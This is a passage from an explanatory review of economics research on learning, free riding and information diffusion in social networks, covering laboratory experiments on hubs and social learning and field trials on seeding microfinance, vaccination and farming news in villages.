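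In small groups, the hub behaved almost exactly as the influencer equilibrium predicts. In large groups, the two leading players worked much harder than it predicts and earned less than half as much as their followers. A hub that exerts an effort of 20, pays for no links and gets nothing from anyone else earns −4 points, while each follower earns 121.

The leaders' extra effort reduced their own earnings but benefited the group. Each unit of effort beyond 14 costs the hub 11 points and is worth 1 point to each person who can use it in full, so in a group of 50 the total benefit can far exceed the cost. By the paper's payoff formula, a group of that size earns about 4,250 points in either equilibrium and about 5,900 if a single hub chooses 20 units. Competition for followers partly corrected the hub's tendency to produce only as much as it wants for itself.

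Choi and colleagues then repeated the experiment with everyone's earnings visible, as a coloured border around each person on the screen. This changed little in small groups. In large groups, the most connected person chose 61 per cent less effort than before and the second most connected 68 per cent less. The most common effort among these two was now zero. Their earnings rose sharply, and everyone else's fell by at least a tenth. Whether hubs in large groups invested heavily or free rode therefore depended on whether people could see each other's earnings.

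Choi and colleagues believe that participants in the first version of the experiment did not realise how little the hubs were earning, because working that out in a group of a hundred means following dozens of changing links and efforts. But seeing others' earnings could also have changed behaviour in other ways, for example by prompting people to imitate whoever earned most. The 2024 version of the paper, *Connectors and Influencers* (2022), again attributes departures from equilibrium to the complexity of the network. The February 2026 version covers only groups of 8 and 50, and reports the same contrast between inactive and overactive hubs.

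The evidence on large groups is weaker than it looks from the number of participants, because each version had only four groups of 50 and three groups of 100, and members of a group all react to the same few leaders. The standard errors allow for repeated choices by the same person but not for this dependence within groups, so they probably make the estimates look too precise. In groups of 100, the rise in the leader's earnings was smaller and too uncertain to rely on.

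Networks that people form themselves are also not always this unequal, and whether a hub emerges depends on what the links are for. *Large Scale Experiments on Networks*, by Choi, Goyal and Moisan, compares three games on the same platform: one about forming links alone, one that adds a public good, and one about trading through intermediaries. In almost every case people formed few links and used them efficiently, but some networks were centralised and unequal while others were dispersed and equal, as the theory for each game predicts.

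### Free riding when information is for sale

Traders in a laboratory market faced a more direct temptation to free ride. In Halim, Riyanto and Roy's *Costly Information Acquisition, Social Networks, and Asset Prices*, they could buy signals about an asset and also learn from the signals their neighbours had bought. Traders with neighbours to learn from bought less information. Trading volume rose and prices reflected the available information better, but less information was available.

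In some activities, people have reason to do more, rather than less, when their neighbours do more, as when colleagues use the same software. Theory then predicts that a person's effort is proportional to their Bonacich centrality, which counts their links, their contacts' links and so on, giving less weight to each further step. For example, if everyone in a star with four leaves does 1 unit plus a quarter of their neighbours' total effort, the hub does about 2.67 units and each leaf about 1.67.

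Choi, Goyal and colleagues tested the prediction that more central people put in more effort in *Experimental Evidence on the Relation between Network Centrality and Individual Choice*. More central people did put in more effort, but the difference was smaller than predicted. So position affects effort in the direction the theory predicts, whether being central raises or lowers the incentive, but people respond to it less than fully rational players would.

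### How people combine what they hear

*Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks*, by Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri, examines whether people weigh what they hear like Bayesian learners or simply average it like DeGroot learners. It reports an experiment run with 665 villagers in India in 2011 and repeated with 350 students at a university in Mexico City in 2017.

One experiment placed people in networks of seven. Each person got a private signal about which of two states was true and made a guess. In every later round, they saw their neighbours' previous guesses and guessed again. Since people could pass on only their guesses, not their confidence, a DeGroot learner here follows the majority.

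Chandrasekhar and colleagues show that majority followers can get stuck in what they call a clan, a set of people who each have more links inside the set than outside it. Suppose three farmers are all linked to each other and each has one other contact. Once the three agree, each always sees at least two of three contacts agreeing with them, so they never change their minds, even if the rest of the village disagrees.

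If each farmer's own signal is right 70 per cent of the time, all three start wrong with probability 2.7 per cent. In a district with a thousand such trios, about 27 would be stuck from the first round, and a larger district would have proportionally more. Under the same conditions, a large network of Bayesian learners would come to agree on the truth, as long as nobody had too many contacts. DeGroot learners who could pass on exact estimates would also come to agree on the truth.

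The experiment's networks were designed to tell the two kinds of learner apart, using four tests:

| What people did that Bayesian learners would not | Indian villagers | Mexican students |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed with a clan's wrong guess when Bayesians would have switched | 94.6% | 30.3% |
| Failed to copy a neighbour who saw everything they saw and more | 82.9% | 54.5% |
| Reacted to neighbours' new guesses after learning which way most of the original signals pointed | 94.5% | 60.0% |
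| Reacted to a neighbour who saw nothing they had not seen themselves | 93.1% | 61.4% |

The first two tests assume that everyone in the network is Bayesian and knows that the others are. A Bayesian who suspects that a neighbour is naive may have good reason not to copy them. Failing either of the last two tests is stronger evidence that someone is not Bayesian, because a Bayesian would pass them whatever the others were like.

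Chandrasekhar and colleagues also estimated the share of Bayesian learners directly. It was 10 per cent among the villagers, with a standard error of 13 points, and 50 per cent among the students, with a standard error of about 18 points. The villagers' behaviour is therefore compatible with no Bayesians at all. The gap between the two groups is large but less than two standard errors, so it is uncertain too. The comparison also cannot show whether education explains the gap, because the groups differed in many other ways.

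The estimates also rest on a simplification. People sometimes make guesses that neither type of learner would make, and the model can't explain these, so Chandrasekhar and colleagues use each person's choices only up to the first such guess. The alternative was a model in which everyone allows for everyone else's mistakes, but they calculated that this would take a computer about 377 million years for networks of seven, compared with 4.5 hours for networks of three.

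Earlier experiments suggest that larger networks are harder for people to reason about, as they are for computers. Chandrasekhar and colleagues cite Choi and others (2005), whose participants behaved like Bayesians in networks of three, and Corazzini and others (2012), whose participants counted information twice in networks of four. The difficulty of tracing an opinion to its source grows very quickly as people are added.

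### Royal families and stubborn pockets

Networks of seven people are too small to include anyone with a large audience. In *Learning in Networks*, Choi, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had people guess repeatedly in three large networks: an Erdős–Rényi network, in which links are random; a network of separate communities with few links between them; and a network with a "royal family", a small group that everyone could see in addition to their local contacts. Participants in the royal family network were more likely to agree on the wrong answer, and those in the network of communities were more likely to keep disagreeing. DeGroot learning predicts both results.

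This is the best direct evidence that a few very visible people can mislead a group. The same danger exists in Bala and Goyal's model, though the farmers there go wrong because the royals have bad harvests, whereas these participants had only guesses to go on.

In the experiment reported in *Local Signals, Global Stakes* (Brocas and Carrillo, 2025), participants all wanted the group to choose correctly, but they had noisy information and shared it only locally. They agreed on the right action less often in larger networks with fewer local connections and unevenly spread signals. Small pockets of people held on to wrong beliefs, much like the clans that Chandrasekhar and colleagues describe. Undergraduates did better than other participants because they tried different options and were more willing to accept that they might be wrong.

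Having fewer links helped Zollman's simulated researchers but hurt these participants, perhaps partly because the researchers could produce new evidence by testing a treatment. A group that can only share a fixed set of signals has less to gain from limiting the links between its members.

### Crowding out on farms and in gas fields

Outside the laboratory, economists cannot observe how much a farmer would have experimented without neighbours, so they infer it from who adopts a new technology and when. *Learning by Doing and Learning from Others* (Foster and Rosenzweig, 1995) uses data on rural Indian households during the Green Revolution, when high-yielding seeds were new and farmers did not know how best to grow them. Farmers made more profit from the seeds when they or their neighbours had more experience growing them. But when deciding how much to plant, farmers did not take full account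 of what their neighbours would learn from it, which is the free-rider problem of the two-armed bandit.

In their 2006 article on sunflower growing in Mozambique, Bandiera and Rasul found a pattern that fits free riding more closely. Farmers who knew a few adopters were more likely to plant sunflowers than farmers who knew none, but among farmers who knew many, the chance of adopting fell with each further adopter. Farmers who were already well informed were less influenced by what others did, as one would expect if that influence came from information.

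Neither study is conclusive. Farmers who know many adopters may differ from other farmers in ways that also affect whether they plant. Someone who knows fifteen adopters and still has not planted sunflowers may have unsuitable land or dislike the crop. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn also note that such studies examine how one farmer responds to others and do not follow information through the whole network. They can therefore show that crowding out exists, but not whether a village with more links learns less in total.

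The shale gas study by Fetter and colleagues (2020) comes closer, because a change in disclosure rules altered what firms could see. Firms learned more from each other's choice of chemicals and innovated less. The models predict this when links are added, but disclosure can discourage innovation in two ways. A firm may wait for its rivals' results, which is free riding, or it may hold back because rivals can copy whatever it discovers. Farmers selling into a large market lose little when others copy them, so a village might lose less from openness than the gas industry did.

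### Whom to tell first

Governments and charities often want to spread an existing finding but can afford to train or inform only a few people, so they must choose whom to start with. These people are called seeds. Banerjee, Chandrasekhar and colleagues (2013), in *The Diffusion of Microfinance*, studied 43 Indian villages where a lender introduced small loans by first telling people it considered leaders, such as teachers and shopkeepers. The researchers had already mapped who talked to whom. Villages whose leaders were better placed in the network later had more borrowers.

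One of the paper's measures of how well placed a person is, diffusion centrality, is the expected total number of times that people hear a piece of news that starts with that person, if it passes along each link with probability q for a fixed number of rounds. This depends on more than how many contacts the person has. In a star network with five leaves, if q is one half and there are two rounds, the hub scores 3.75 and each leaf scores 1.75. A leaf's score is fairly high because its one contact is linked to everyone else.

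By the paper's estimates, households that took a loan were seven times as likely to pass on the news as informed households that did not. But there were so many non-borrowers that news from them still led to about a third of all borrowing. Once a household knew about the loans, having informed friends who borrowed did not make it more likely to borrow. Borrowing therefore spread through information, which a household can get from a single contact.

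The lender's choice of leaders was not random, so the better connected villages might have borrowed more anyway. In *Using Gossips to Spread Information* (2019), Banerjee and colleagues used randomised trials to test whom to tell first. They asked villagers who would be good at spreading news, without mapping the networks. In 521 villages in Haryana, they told either these nominees or randomly chosen people about monthly immunisation camps. Where nominees got the information, 22 per cent more children were vaccinated each month. In a smaller trial in 213 villages in Karnataka, news also travelled further from nominees.

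Villagers do not need to know the whole network to name people who are good at spreading information. When someone's news travels widely, others also hear about that person often, so villagers only need to notice whom they keep hearing about.

*Can Network Theory-Based Targeting Increase Technology Adoption?* (Beaman, BenYishay and colleagues, 2021) reports an attempt to spread a new farming technique in 200 villages in Malawi by training a few "seed" farmers in each. In some villages, government extension workers picked the seed farmers as usual. In others, the researchers chose them using network data and a model of how the technique might spread. Choosing seed farmers by network theory could lead to more adoption than the usual approach. The results fitted complex contagion, since most farmers needed to learn from more than one person before adopting the technique.

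These results suggest that choosing seeds carefully helps information spread. Akbarpour, Malladi and Saberi argue in *Just a Few Seeds More* that choosing a few more seeds at random may work even better. They compare seeds chosen with perfect knowledge of the network to a slightly larger number chosen at random. In several common models of diffusion, the larger random group reaches more people.

The unequal village from the section on diffusion shows why. If each link passes the news along with probability 20 per cent, news from a hub takes off with probability 92 per cent and news from a random farmer with probability 28 per cent. News given to eight random farmers takes off with probability 93 per cent, slightly more than for one hub. Once the news takes off, it reaches 28 per cent of the village wherever it started. The number of extra farmers needed does not depend on the size of the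 village, so in a village of ten thousand, telling seven more farmers could replace a survey of everyone's friends.

This depends on one contact being enough for a farmer to adopt. Suppose a hundred farmers stand in a ring, each linked to the two nearest on either side, and adopt a technique only after two of their contacts have. If the two seeds are neighbours, the technique spreads to everyone. If they are chosen at random, it spreads only if they are within four places of each other, which happens about 8 per cent of the time. The number of random seeds needed also grows with the size of the village. Eight give a 94 per cent chance of spread in a ring of a hundred, but a ring of a thousand needs about 24 to reach 90 per cent.

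The disagreement therefore comes mostly from differences in what is spreading. For a loan offer or the date of a vaccination camp, a few more random seeds may well match careful targeting. For an unfamiliar farming technique, the results from Malawi suggest that seeds should have contacts in common. The Haryana trial compares nominees with random people but doesn't test whether a few more random people would have done as well. Even where targeting works better, asking villagers to nominate people takes much less effort than mapping their friendships.

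### What measured networks miss

Most field studies depend on a list of who is linked to whom, which usually comes from asking people. Chandrasekhar and Jackson warn that these lists can be unreliable because surveys are expensive, people forget contacts or tire of naming them, and some prefer not to say. Researchers also have to decide which relationships count, and the friends a farmer visits may not be the people who influence what the farmer plants.

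Missing links can bias a study's conclusions as well as make them less precise. Suppose a survey of the unequal village records each link with probability one half. A farmer with two contacts appears to have none a quarter of the time, and the average hub appears to have 11 contacts instead of 22. On the recorded network, the chance of passing the news along a link would have to exceed 17 per cent for the news to spread widely, but the true threshold is 8 per cent. A researcher who trusted the survey would expect news with a 12 per cent chance of passing along each link to die out, when it could spread widely.

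Even with a perfect map of the network, researchers face a second problem. An ordinary trial compares treated people with untreated ones and assumes that treating one person does not affect another. A study of diffusion breaks this assumption because it treats some people in order to affect others. If news spreads perfectly, telling any one person informs the entire village, so researchers can learn nothing from a single village about whom to tell.

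Chandrasekhar and Jackson recommend finding many parts of a network that are far enough apart to count as separate observations, or using many separate villages, as Banerjee and colleagues did. The number of cases to compare can still grow quickly. If a farmer has ten contacts and only the number of informed ones matters, there are 22 possible situations, counting whether the farmer was told directly. Researchers can reduce this number by assuming that each additional informed contact has the same effect, but this fails if people need to hear from two sources before they act.
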